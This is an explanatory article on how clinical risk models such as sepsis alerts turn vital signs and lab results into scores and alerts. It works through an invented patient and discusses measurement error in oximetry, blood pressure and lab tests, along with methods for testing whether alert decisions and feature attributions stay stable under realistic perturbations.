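# How small changes in vital signs and lab values affect clinical risk predictions and their explanations

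## What does a clinical risk model produce?

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a medical outcome, such as death in hospital, transfer to intensive care, or sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection). The inputs are mostly vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and lab results, such as creatinine and white cell count. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes risk prediction from diagnosis. A diagnostic model detects a disease that is usually already present, while a risk model estimates the chance of one in the near or distant future.

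Many hospitals already use these models. Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

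The inputs to a clinical risk model are never quite steady. A finger probe may read 92 percent oxygen saturation and then 91 a minute later, or a blood result may reach the record an hour late. Researchers use the term robustness for how well a model's output holds up under such changes. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covered 274 papers and found that disturbed inputs were the most common concern, though images were the most common kind of data and clinical records made up only about a sixth of the cases. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a patient's recorded input, made to see how the output responds. Judging that response requires knowing what the output consists of, which means following a record through a model.

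### From readings to inputs

In an invented example, a hospital ward patient's monitor records oxygen saturation (SpO2, the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) of 93, 92 and 91 percent within one hour, and a heart rate of 104 beats per minute. The latest lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is 2.1 mmol/L, from a sample taken some hours earlier. The model needs one number per feature at each time step, so software has to reduce these readings to a single row.

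The usual first step is to divide the patient's record into hourly intervals. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang and Ghassemi, 2019) presents an open pipeline that does this for MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and also converts units and handles outliers. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego that also uses hourly intervals. When an hour holds several readings of the same vital sign, COMPOSER uses their median. For the invented patient, the model would therefore receive an SpO2 of 92 and not the reading of 91. If the nurse had charted only the 91, the model would have received that value instead.

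Lactate has no new value this hour, so the pipeline fills the gap with the patient's most recent measurement, a method called carry-forward. If there is no earlier measurement, COMPOSER uses the mean. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) uses the same two rules, which come from earlier intensive care benchmarks. *Evaluating the Predictive Potential of an AI-Driven Deep Learning Model* describes a Korean ward model, approved for clinical use, that also carries values forward but falls back on normal values instead of means. With either fallback, the model receives an unremarkable lactate for a patient whose lactate has never been measured. The second version of Epic's model can accept missing values. At the health system in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it replaced missing oxygen delivery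 with room air and left all other missing values unfilled.

Carry-forward hides the age of a value, and COMPOSER's developers tried to put the age back in. Their model also receives the time since each variable was last measured, and it multiplies each standardised value by a weight that shrinks as the value gets older:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours / 24)))

A new value has weight 1. Training starts with α = 1, which gives a six-hour-old value a weight of 0.88 and a day-old value a weight of 0.54. It then adjusts α for each variable. A standardised value of zero is the training average, so as a lactate result ages, the model's input moves towards that average from hour to hour, even without a new blood test.

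### Score, threshold and alert

From the finished row the model computes a risk score: the probability of the outcome for this patient at this time. A logistic model, the traditional kind, adds up its features on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.25 has log-odds of −1.10. The following model is as invented as the patient, with coefficients that make the arithmetic easy and have no clinical standing:

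log-odds = −3.0 + 0.20 × (96 − SpO2) + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.50 × (lactate − 1.5)

With SpO2 92, heart rate 104 and lactate 2.1, the three terms are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.30. The log-odds are −1.18, which p = 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)) converts to a risk score of 0.235.

COMPOSER calculates its probability with a neural network, and the second Epic model uses a large set of decision trees. The Epic model gives a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that a higher score means a higher risk but is not an absolute probability. A score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis, and a two-point rise does not correspond to a fixed increase in risk.

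To decide when staff should act on a predicted probability, the hospital sets a decision threshold, the risk score at or above which the model classifies a patient as high risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the harms of treating patients unnecessarily and of missing those who need treatment. Their example is an ovarian tumour model with a 10 percent threshold for advanced surgery. Choosing that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour. By the same reasoning, choosing the invented model's threshold of 0.25 means accepting up to three false alarms for each correct one.

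Developers often fix the share of cases they want to catch (the sensitivity) and use their data to find the threshold that achieves it. COMPOSER's thresholds, set for 80 percent sensitivity, were 0.561 in intensive care and 0.414 in the emergency department, so a score of 0.5 counts as high risk in the emergency department but low risk in intensive care. For the second Epic model, Wong's team found that the score needed for 60 percent sensitivity ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for requiring a minimum sensitivity, because the threshold that achieves it depends on how common the disease is and how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it. With either method, people choose the threshold, and a patient's physiology need not change at that exact score.

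The invented patient's risk score of 0.235 is just below the alert threshold of 0.25. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, measured in log-odds, and for this patient it is 0.08. If SpO2 is 91 instead of 92, the log-odds rise by 0.20, the risk score becomes 0.273 and the model raises an alert. A heart rate of 107 instead of 104 adds 0.09 to the log-odds, which gives a score of 0.252 and also raises an alert. A heart rate of 106 gives 0.246 and no alert. A change of class, such as from no alert to alert, is called a flip. It happens when a patient crosses the decision boundary, which consists of all the combinations of SpO2, heart rate and lactate that give a score of exactly 0.25.

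A change of class usually passes through another layer of software before a message appears on a screen. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Every hour, a platform pulls the data and writes the score and the top features into the patient's record. If the score is above the threshold, a nurse who opens the chart sees an alert with the main reasons for the score. After the nurse responds, the alert stays silent for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the response. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, the first score above the threshold opens an episode, which closes only after a sustained period below the threshold, so a score hovering near the threshold does not trigger an alert at every crossing. Not every system limits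 repeat alerts in this way. In a research design described in *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (Jalali, Tang and colleagues, 2021), the model rescores a patient whenever new data arrive and can alert at the first crossing.

COMPOSER also compares each input with examples from its training data. If the input is too different from them, the model labels it "indeterminate" instead of scoring it. Between 75 and 86 percent of prediction windows passed this check. In principle, a small change in a vital sign or lab value could therefore move a patient from having a score to having none.

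### Why a good AUROC can hide flips

The main performance figure reported for most published models is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every score from the ovarian tumour model by 100. The AUROC would not change, but clinicians following the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

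A less drastic version of this can happen on a ward if every oxygen probe reads one point too low. In the invented model, this raises each patient's log-odds by 0.20. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but every patient whose risk score was between about 0.214 and 0.25 now triggers an alert.

Flips that change the order of patients also have little effect on the AUROC, because it averages over so many pairs. The validation study for the ovarian tumour model had 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which makes 199,640 pairs, and the AUROC was 0.91. If a perturbation moved one woman with a malignant tumour above five women with benign ones in the ranking, the AUROC would rise by only 0.000025, even though she might have crossed the threshold for a different operation.

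Some models rescore patients all day, but evaluators commonly reduce a whole hospital stay to its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues did this for the second Epic model, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else, and got an AUROC of 0.86. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC dropped to 0.62. Under the first method, a score that crosses the threshold and drops back five times counts the same as one that crosses once and stays there, if their peaks match.

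### Where the list of reasons comes from

The reasons in an alert are based on feature attributions. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to a single prediction, compared with a reference input.

attribution = coefficient × (value − reference)

In the invented model, the reference is a patient with SpO2 96, heart rate 80 and lactate 1.5, whose log-odds are −3.0 and whose risk is 0.047. The coefficient of SpO2 is −0.20, negative because lower saturation means higher risk, so an SpO2 of 92 contributes −0.20 × (92 − 96) = 0.80. Heart rate contributes 0.72 and lactate 0.30. Together the three contributions raise the log-odds by 1.82, from −3.0 to −1.18.

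More complicated models have no single coefficient to multiply by, so other methods are needed to attribute their predictions to features. The best known is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, called the base value. It adds the patient's features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages these shifts over every possible order. The attributions and the base value add up to the model's output. In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and SHAP reduces to the rule above with each feature's average as its reference. For this case the paper gives the base value as the model's intercept, which is correct only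 if the features are centred on their averages, as they are in the invented model if 96, 80 and 1.5 are the averages. In a tree model or a neural network the order matters, because a high lactate may count for more once the heart rate is known to be high. Forty features have about a trillion subsets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample of them.

To explain one prediction, LIME generates many altered versions of the patient's record, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee argue that because LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, its attributions may not add up to the model's output. LIME is also subject to explainer sampling noise, meaning that a second run on the same patient can return different numbers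 because the altered versions are a random sample.

Integrated gradients suits models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. The method averages the model's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from the reference input to the patient's input, then multiplies that average by the feature's difference from its reference value. The invented model's log-odds have constant slopes, so the results are again 0.80, 0.72 and 0.30.

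### Three outputs that move separately

Small changes to the invented patient's readings affect the score, the class and the explanation in different combinations.

| SpO2 | Heart rate | Lactate | Risk score | Alert | Attributions: SpO2, heart rate, lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 104 | 2.1 | 0.235 | no | 0.80, 0.72, 0.30 |
| 92 | 106 | 2.1 | 0.246 | no | 0.80, 0.78, 0.30 |
| 92 | 107 | 2.1 | 0.252 | yes | 0.80, 0.81, 0.30 |
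| 91 | 104 | 2.1 | 0.273 | yes | 1.00, 0.72, 0.30 |
| 93 | 104 | 2.5 | 0.235 | no | 0.60, 0.72, 0.50 |

In a model of this form, any change in a single reading changes the score. The class stays the same when heart rate rises by two beats per minute but changes with the third, when the score rises by only 0.006. In the last row, a better saturation and a worse lactate cancel exactly, so the score and class are the same as at the start. But the leading reason changes from SpO2 to heart rate, even though heart rate has not changed.

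The model stays fixed in all of this. Retraining it on other patients would change the coefficients too (refit instability). Real models also have far more than three inputs.

The two alerts in the table would also show a nurse different main reasons. When SpO2 is 91, low oxygen saturation ranks first by a wide margin. When heart rate is 107, heart rate ranks first, but only by 0.81 to 0.80. If an alert shows only the order of the reasons, the nurse can't see that the second ranking is nearly a tie. Whether the second alert counts as a different explanation depends on whether one compares the ranks or the numbers.

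## How large is a small change in a vital sign or lab value?

The hypothetical patient's alert depended on a change of one percentage point in oxygen saturation or three beats per minute in heart rate. Either change is small if it could occur while the patient's condition stays the same, because of device error, a nurse's rounding, or the body's normal fluctuation. This background variation is much larger for some inputs than for others.

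### Oxygen saturation

A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and estimates SpO2 from how much of each the blood absorbs. The reference value, SaO2, comes from a laboratory analysis of blood from an artery. Regulators summarise the gap between the two as the accuracy root mean square, or ARMS:

ARMS = √(mean of (SpO2 − SaO2)²)

ARMS combines bias, the average difference between the device reading and the blood sample value, with random scatter around that average. ARMS² is approximately bias² plus the squared standard deviation of the errors.

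The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends an ARMS below 3 percent. Manufacturers would show this in at least 150 healthy volunteers of varied skin tone, at saturations from 70 to 100 percent. If a device has no bias and its errors follow a bell curve, an ARMS of 3 means that about one reading in three differs from the arterial value by more than 3 points, and about one in twenty differs by roughly 6 points or more.

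The draft also limits the difference in bias between skin-tone groups to less than 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85 percent and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 percent. These limits are not yet in force. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising the guidance was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

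Pulse oximeter errors in sick patients can exceed those found in laboratory studies. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) compared three oximeters with arterial blood in 100 patients in Brazil. The hospital's bedside monitor had an ARMS of 2.91 percent, and two fingertip devices had 3.36 and 3.61. Most of this error was scatter, with standard deviations of 2.85 to 3.33 points and average errors of 0.61 to 1.45. The study left out patients whose circulation was too poor for a finger reading, so errors across a whole unit may be larger. Philips (2026) reports a lower ARMS of 1.6 percent for a newly cleared clip sensor, but that is the manufacturer's own figure, from desaturation studies.

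The one-point change that triggered the invented patient's alert is tiny compared with a scatter of about 3 points. But adding independent noise of that size to every hourly reading would be a mistake, because the standard deviation pools many patients and part of each patient's error probably persists. A probe that reads two points high on someone's finger at noon may well read high again at one o'clock. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 is appropriate for testing whether the model would have raised an alert if it had received the arterial value. Testing whether a second reading from the same probe would also trigger the alert requires repeated readings from that probe on stable patients, which will usually vary less.

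### Errors that move a whole group one way

A systematic error shifts a whole group's readings in the same direction, whereas random errors raise some patients' readings and lower others. Skin tone is the best-studied cause of systematic error in oximetry. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that the English health service had given COVID patients to use at home. They collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 adults in 24 intensive care units and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. At the same arterial saturation, SpO2 was on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, depending on the device.

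A difference of that size can matter when a threshold is involved. Martin and colleagues counted how often a device showed more than 94 percent when the arterial value was 92 percent or lower. This happened in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of such measurements for patients with light skin and in 7.6 to 62.2 percent for patients with dark skin.

Barros and colleagues found no effect of skin tone, but their study could easily have missed one. Only 10 of their 100 patients were in the darkest skin category, compared with 150 in the English study, and the confidence intervals for the difference between dark and light skin were several points wide. They also found that the oximeters overestimated more in older patients, by 0.05 to 0.06 points per year of age. Between patients 40 years apart in age, that is a difference of 2 points or more, which is larger than the skin-tone difference in the English data.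 This age effect rests on one small study, however. Both studies found that oximeters tend to overestimate when the true saturation is low, so a single error size for the whole range is an approximation.

In the invented model, each one-point drop in SpO2 adds 0.20 to the log-odds. If the patient has dark skin and the monitor reading of 92 corresponds to 91.4 in a patient with light skin (a bias of 0.6), correcting for the bias raises the risk score from 0.235 to 0.257. Correcting for a bias of 1.5 raises it to 0.293. Either correction would trigger an alert that the uncorrected reading did not.

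The two kinds of error therefore need separate tests. Random noise may move as many patients into the alert group as out of it, so the total number of alerts can stay about the same. A bias in one group's readings reduces that group's alerts without changing anyone else's. Unlike the ward-wide shift described earlier, it can also change the AUROC, because patients in the affected group move down the ranking relative to the others. Taking the median of several readings reduces random error but not a bias that all of them share.

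To test for the skin-tone bias, a tester can subtract 0.6 to 1.5 points from the affected patients' SpO2 and rerun the model. Hospital records rarely include a measurement of skin tone, and Martin and colleagues regard ethnicity and race as seriously flawed substitutes. If no better measure is available, the tester can apply the shift to every patient and report how many alerts it adds. However, the English study tested home oximeters, not the bedside monitors that supply most hospital records.

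### Heart rate, respiratory rate and blood pressure

For these three signs, much of the variation comes from how staff take the reading. A nurse who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result can record only even numbers, and one missed breath lowers the recorded rate by 2 per minute. If the nurse counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, one missed breath lowers it by 4. Similarly, miscounting one beat in a 15-second manual pulse check changes the recorded rate by 4 beats per minute, more than the 3 that separated the invented patient from an alert.

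A monitor removes the counting error but introduces others. An oximeter also reports a pulse rate, and in its draft the FDA asks manufacturers to show that this rate stays accurate when the patient moves and when the pulse signal is weak. The FDA leaves the required accuracy to each device's specification, so a tester should look up the specification for each monitor in use.

For automatic blood pressure cuffs, the international standard ISO 81060-2 allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. People taking manual readings also often round to a value that ends in zero. Rounding to the nearest 10 mmHg can shift a reading by up to 5 mmHg, and if the true values are evenly spread, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of 2.9 mmHg. Systolic pressures of 118 and 122 would both be recorded as 120. A test of a risk model that changes blood pressure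 by 1 or 2 mmHg therefore makes a smaller change than routine measurement and rounding can introduce.

### Lab values and the reference change value

Lab results vary for two reasons. Analytical variation is the difference between repeated measurements of the same sample. Within-person biological variation is how much the substance fluctuates around its usual level in a person whose condition is stable. Laboratories express each as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and write CVa for analytical variation and CVi for within-person variation.

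Because the two sources are independent, their squares add up, and a single result has a total variation of √(CVa² + CVi²). Comparing two results means comparing two such values, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much. Multiplying by z, which is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, gives the reference change value:

RCV = √2 · z · √(CVa² + CVi²)

In a stable person, 95 percent of the differences between two results should be smaller than this. Estimates of CVi for healthy adults are about 4.5 percent for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and about 0.5 percent for sodium. This example uses assumed CVa values of 2 percent for creatinine and 0.7 percent for sodium. A hospital laboratory has its own CVa values from its routine quality checks.

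For creatinine, √(2² + 4.5²) is 4.9, and multiplying by 2.77 (√2 times 1.96) gives an RCV of 13.6 percent. A rise from 100 to 110 µmol/L is within the range of normal variation, while a rise to 120 is probably real. For sodium the RCV is only 2.4 percent, so at 140 mmol/L a change of more than about 3 mmol/L is unlikely to be noise.

The RCV is the upper limit of a small change, so it should not be used as the typical size of random noise. Without the factor of 1.96, the formula gives the standard deviation of the difference between two blood draws, which is 7.0 percent for creatinine. Between two runs of the same tube, biological variation does not contribute, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 2, or 2.8 percent. A test report should specify which comparison it uses, because the two standard deviations differ by a factor of 2.5.

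Estimates of CVi come mostly from healthy people, and values in a patient with sepsis will fluctuate more, partly because the illness is changing. The RCV formula also treats rises and falls as symmetrical, which fails for substances that vary widely. If an analyte's total variation were 40 percent, the RCV would be 111 percent, but a concentration cannot fall by more than 100 percent. For such analytes, adding the noise to the logarithm of the value works better because doubling and halving then count as equal steps. Lactate is a natural candidate because its distribution has a long upper tail.

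### Why one percentage or one standard deviation does not fit every input

The simplest test changes every input by the same percentage. For the invented patient, a 5 percent change lowers SpO2 from 92 to 87.4, a serious deterioration that changes the log-odds by 0.92. The same percentage raises lactate from 2.1 to 2.2 mmol/L, which is one step in the last digit and changes the log-odds by 0.05. It would raise a sodium of 140 to 147, a change of twice the RCV that puts it above the usual normal range. The result can also depend on the unit. Adding 5 percent to a temperature of 37 °C gives 38.9 °C, but adding 5 percent to the same temperature in Fahrenheit gives 103.5 °F, which is 39.7 °C.

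Scaling by the spread of the cohort puts all features on a common footing, but the spread measures how much patients differ from one another, which has little to do with how precisely anyone can measure one of them. If a ward includes several people with kidney failure, creatinine might have a standard deviation of 110 µmol/L. Noise of half a standard deviation could then raise a patient's creatinine from 80 to 135. Clinicians would suspect acute kidney injury from this 69 percent rise, which is five times the RCV. Scaling by the range is worse, because a single extreme patient can set it. If lactate in the data runs from 0.5 to 20, adding 10 percent of the range nearly doubles the invented patient's value, from 2.1 to about 4.

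The half-standard-deviation rule can also make the noise too small for other inputs. In the English oximeter study, the middle half of arterial saturations lay between 94 and 97 percent. If the saturations were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. Half of that is 1.1 points, roughly a third of the scatter that Barros and colleagues measured. A tester who applies the rule to every input would therefore overstate the uncertainty in creatinine and understate it in SpO2.

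### Noise taken from measurements, and noise chosen by convention

Hinestrosa, Sears and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, derived their noise from their own data. Their logistic model is designed to detect early pancreatic cancer using seven proteins carried by extracellular vesicles, tiny membrane-wrapped particles that cells release into the blood. They trained it on 105 patients with cancer and 545 without.

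For each protein, the team calculated the coefficient of variation within each patient's measurements and averaged it over all patients. They then changed every value at random, by at most one coefficient of variation in 68 percent of the data and by between one and two in the other 32 percent. This roughly imitates a bell curve without the extreme tails. If the changes are spread evenly within each band, their standard deviation is 0.99 times the measured variation. The team repeated the procedure to produce 100 perturbed datasets.

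| | Original training data | Mean of 100 perturbed datasets | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.962 to 0.971 |
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 92.7% | 89.6% to 96.0% |
| Specificity | 91.0% | 89.4% | 87.7% to 90.9% |

The AUC (also called the AUROC) barely changed. The drop in specificity means that, on average, about nine more of the 545 people without cancer would have received a positive result. This is a net figure, so the number of people whose result changed in either direction may be higher.

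The result warrants some caution. The test perturbed data from the same patients the model was trained on, so it shows sensitivity to noise under favourable conditions. The measured variation also seems to reflect the assay's reproducibility more than week-to-week changes in a person's blood. Still, readers who doubt the noise level can check it against the reported variation of each protein.

In a contrasting example from outside risk prediction, Lange, Adaçay and colleagues (2026) scored how patients walk from ordinary video in *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson’s disease*. They added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of up to 50 percent of each feature's standard deviation in the cohort. The ranking of the scores stayed close to the original, with a median correlation of 0.91, and the expected effects of medication remained significant in all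 50 repetitions at each noise level.

This is an informative stress test, since the score tolerated a good deal of disturbance. But it can't establish how the score would behave under the errors that video analysis actually makes, because the 50 percent figure isn't based on measurements of those errors. The true figure could be 10 percent for one feature and 80 percent for another.

### Keeping the altered record possible

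Even noise of the right size can produce impossible values. SpO2 cannot exceed 100, but if a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to a reading of 99, 37 percent of the results will be above 100. Cutting these back to 100 lowers the average by about 0.8 points, introducing a small bias. Redrawing the noise until the value is possible also lowers the average. Near a limit, the tester should therefore check the average of the altered values as well as their range. The tester should also round altered values the same way as the originals, because a model trained on whole percentages had no SpO2 values such as 91.37 in its training data.

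Related variables need to change together. Diastolic pressure has to stay below systolic pressure, and diluting a blood sample with fluid from a drip lowers both haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells). According to the FDA draft, a poor signal can make both the SpO2 and the pulse rate from an oximeter inaccurate, so errors in SpO2 and heart rate are likely to coincide if a hospital takes both from that device.

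In the gait model, the speeds at which the upper and lower spine rotate have a correlation of 0.89 but opposite weights, +2.09 and −1.83. When both speeds rise together, as they do in real movement, their effects nearly cancel. If a tester adds independent noise of half a standard deviation to each, their combined contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 1.39. If the noise is correlated in the same way as the features, that standard deviation falls to 0.48. Independent noise therefore makes the model look almost three times as sensitive to these two features. If the weights had the same sign, independent noise would make the model look less sensitive than it is.

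When a test alters a value, any features derived from it must be recalculated. For example, some models use the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. At a heart rate of 104 and a pressure of 100, the index is 1.04. If the tester raises the heart rate to 107 without recalculating the index, the record becomes inconsistent. The safest method is to alter the raw readings and run the whole pipeline again. The invented patient's three SpO2 readings were 93, 92 and 91, with a median of 92. Lowering only the first or only the last by one point leaves the median unchanged, while lowering all three gives 91. A test that alters the median directly would miss this difference between an error in a single reading and an error in all three.

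A lactate result carried forward to fill six hourly rows is one measurement with one error, so it should receive one random change that lasts until the next result. Adding separate noise to each row would treat the result as six different measurements. An error in the recorded time of a result instead changes which rows contain the value.

### Perturbation sizes by input

The table gives starting points for adult hospital data. It lists random changes as standard deviations unless the entry describes a counting error. Each shift applies to every reading in a group.

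| Input | Random change | Systematic shift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpO2, compared with arterial blood | about 3 points | 0.6 to 1.5 points between dark and light skin | Barros and colleagues for the random change; Martin and colleagues for the shift |
| Heart rate, counted by hand | 2 or 4 beats per minute for one miscounted beat | check local practice | count over 30 or 15 seconds |
| Heart rate, from a monitor | the device's stated accuracy | the device's stated accuracy | manufacturer's specification |
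| Respiratory rate, counted by hand | 2 or 4 breaths per minute for one miscounted breath | check local practice | count over 30 or 15 seconds |
| Blood pressure, automatic cuff | up to 8 mmHg | up to 5 mmHg | limits in ISO 81060-2 |
| Creatinine, second blood draw | 7.0%, with an outer limit of 13.6% | difference between laboratories or methods | RCV with CVi 4.5% and an assumed CVa of 2% |
| Sodium, second blood draw | 1.2%, with an outer limit of 2.4% | difference between laboratories or methods | RCV with CVi 0.5% and an assumed CVa of 0.7% |
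| Lactate | local CVa and CVi, applied to the logarithm | difference between analysers | RCV method |
| Specialised blood marker | its measured within-patient variation | difference between batches | method of Hinestrosa and colleagues |

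## How is the stability of a prediction tested?

Once a hospital team has chosen realistic error sizes, it can alter stored patient records by those amounts, run the model again and count how many classifications change. The team needs a few thousand past records, the decision threshold the hospital uses, and a copy of the model that runs outside the live system. If the model belongs to a vendor, the vendor may have to supply a test environment or run the test itself.

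### Freeze the model and its preprocessing

Freezing a model means keeping its coefficients or decision trees fixed while the inputs change. The preprocessing has to stay fixed too, so the software should keep using the averages, standard deviations and fill-in values from training. Suppose the team lowers every SpO2 value by one point, and the software then standardises the altered data around their new average. That average is also one point lower, so the model receives the same inputs as before and no prediction changes.

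Before altering any input values, the team should run the frozen copy of the model on the original records and compare the results with the stored scores. *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease* reports this check for a gait score, and the rebuilt scorer's results had a correlation of 1.000 with the stored scores. Correlation does not detect a constant offset, so the team should also check that individual scores match.

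Some published noise studies retrain the model on the altered data, so they don't test how stable an existing model's predictions are. In *Data Quality Degradation on Prediction Models Generated From Continuous Activity*, Hearn, Van den Eynde and colleagues (2023) added noise, gaps or a constant bias to heart rates and step counts from 21 healthy volunteers. On each altered dataset they trained a new random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict an index of cardiac fitness. A bias of up to 150 percent of the average had no effect on the error, because each new model learned the shifted scale. A frozen model can't relearn the scale. If the invented patient's heart rate reached it as 208 instead of 104, the risk score would jump from 0.235 to 0.87. The fitness model also had little accuracy to lose, since its typical error was 0.079, compared with 0.085 for predicting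 the average every time.

In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) also refitted their models, which predicted dementia from the diagnosis codes of 6,794 people. After they switched 5 percent of the codes at random, the largest coefficient in the logistic model fell from 0.98 to 0.37, and a different feature ranked first. Errors in training data can evidently weaken the associations a model learns. But a hospital that already has a model needs to know how that fixed model responds to errors in new readings.

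### Vary one reading at a time

In the simplest test, a sweep, the team raises and lowers one feature for each patient in the smallest steps the record can hold, keeps the others constant, and notes where the predicted class changes. For example, when the team raises the invented patient's lactate from 2.1 mmol/L, the first alert appears at 2.3. The team can then compare the size of the change that triggered the alert with the measurement error for that feature.

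A sweep also shows the shape of the response. The invented model's log-odds change by the same amount at every step, but a model built from decision trees may give the same score for SpO2 values of 95, 94, 93 and 92 and a sharply different one at 91. It helps to continue the sweep well beyond the range of measurement error, to check that the model responds to large changes too. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (2024), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a model should respond to large changes in important variables. If it doesn't, it may have learned too little from the data.

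*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI models, recommends adding noise to one feature at a time and recalculating the model's performance at each noise level. As an example of a tolerance, it gives a drop of less than 5 percent in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. This standard can miss changes in individual patients' predictions. If the noise removes ten correct alerts and creates ten other correct ones, the F1 score stays the same even though the predictions for twenty patients have changed.

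Sweeps that change one input at a time also miss the effects of combinations. For the invented patient, neither a heart rate of 106 nor a lactate of 2.2 triggers an alert alone, but the two together do, because they add 0.11 to the log-odds and the margin is 0.08.

### Add errors to all the readings together

To test combinations, the team makes many copies of each record, adds a random error to every reading in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. Prakash R's team summarises the results for one patient as a volatility:

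volatility = √(mean of (perturbed score − original score)²)

The average of this measure over all patients is useful for comparing models, though there is no natural cutoff for an acceptable average. The largest change among a patient's copies gives a rough worst case. For alerts, the most direct measure is the share of copies in which the alert decision changes. When that share is near 35 percent, its standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 copies and 1.5 points with 1,000.

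As an illustration, assume that repeating the invented patient's measurements a few minutes later would produce errors with standard deviations of 1 point for SpO2, 2 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.1 mmol/L for lactate. If the errors are independent, the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of

√((0.20 × 1)² + (0.03 × 2)² + (0.50 × 0.1)²) = 0.215

The chance of a flip then depends on the patient's margin. The table shows this chance for the invented patient and for three others whose predicted risks are further below the threshold of 0.25.

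| Risk score | Margin in log-odds | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.235 | 0.08 | 35% |
| 0.206 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 0.168 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.109 | 1.00 | about 2 in a million |

Errors in different readings may be correlated. Prakash R and colleagues take the correlation from the data, so if two variables tend to rise together across the dataset, their simulated errors do too. This keeps the altered records realistic, but it comes closer to simulating a slightly different patient than a second measurement of the same one. For example, illness may lower SpO2 and raise heart rate in the same people, but a probe that reads one point low does not raise the heart rate. To imitate measurement error, the team should use the correlation between the errors themselves if it can get it.

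Rounding can erase the small errors added to test a prediction's stability. If the error in SpO2 has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, rounding to whole percentages removes it about 99 percent of the time. Prakash R's team used larger errors for whole-number variables so that they would change at all. In a clinical test, it is better to keep the measured error size and accept that few readings will change.

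Features recorded as categories need error rates instead of standard deviations. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* bases its error rate on published disagreement between laboratories and pathologists, which ranged from 5 to 15 percent for features such as receptor status. The stability test changed 10 percent of values and moved tumour stages only to a neighbouring stage. A ward team could vary a patient's recorded level of consciousness in the same way.

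### Count the flips

The flip rate of a perturbation is the share of patients whose class changes:

flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[class of patient i before ≠ class of patient i after]

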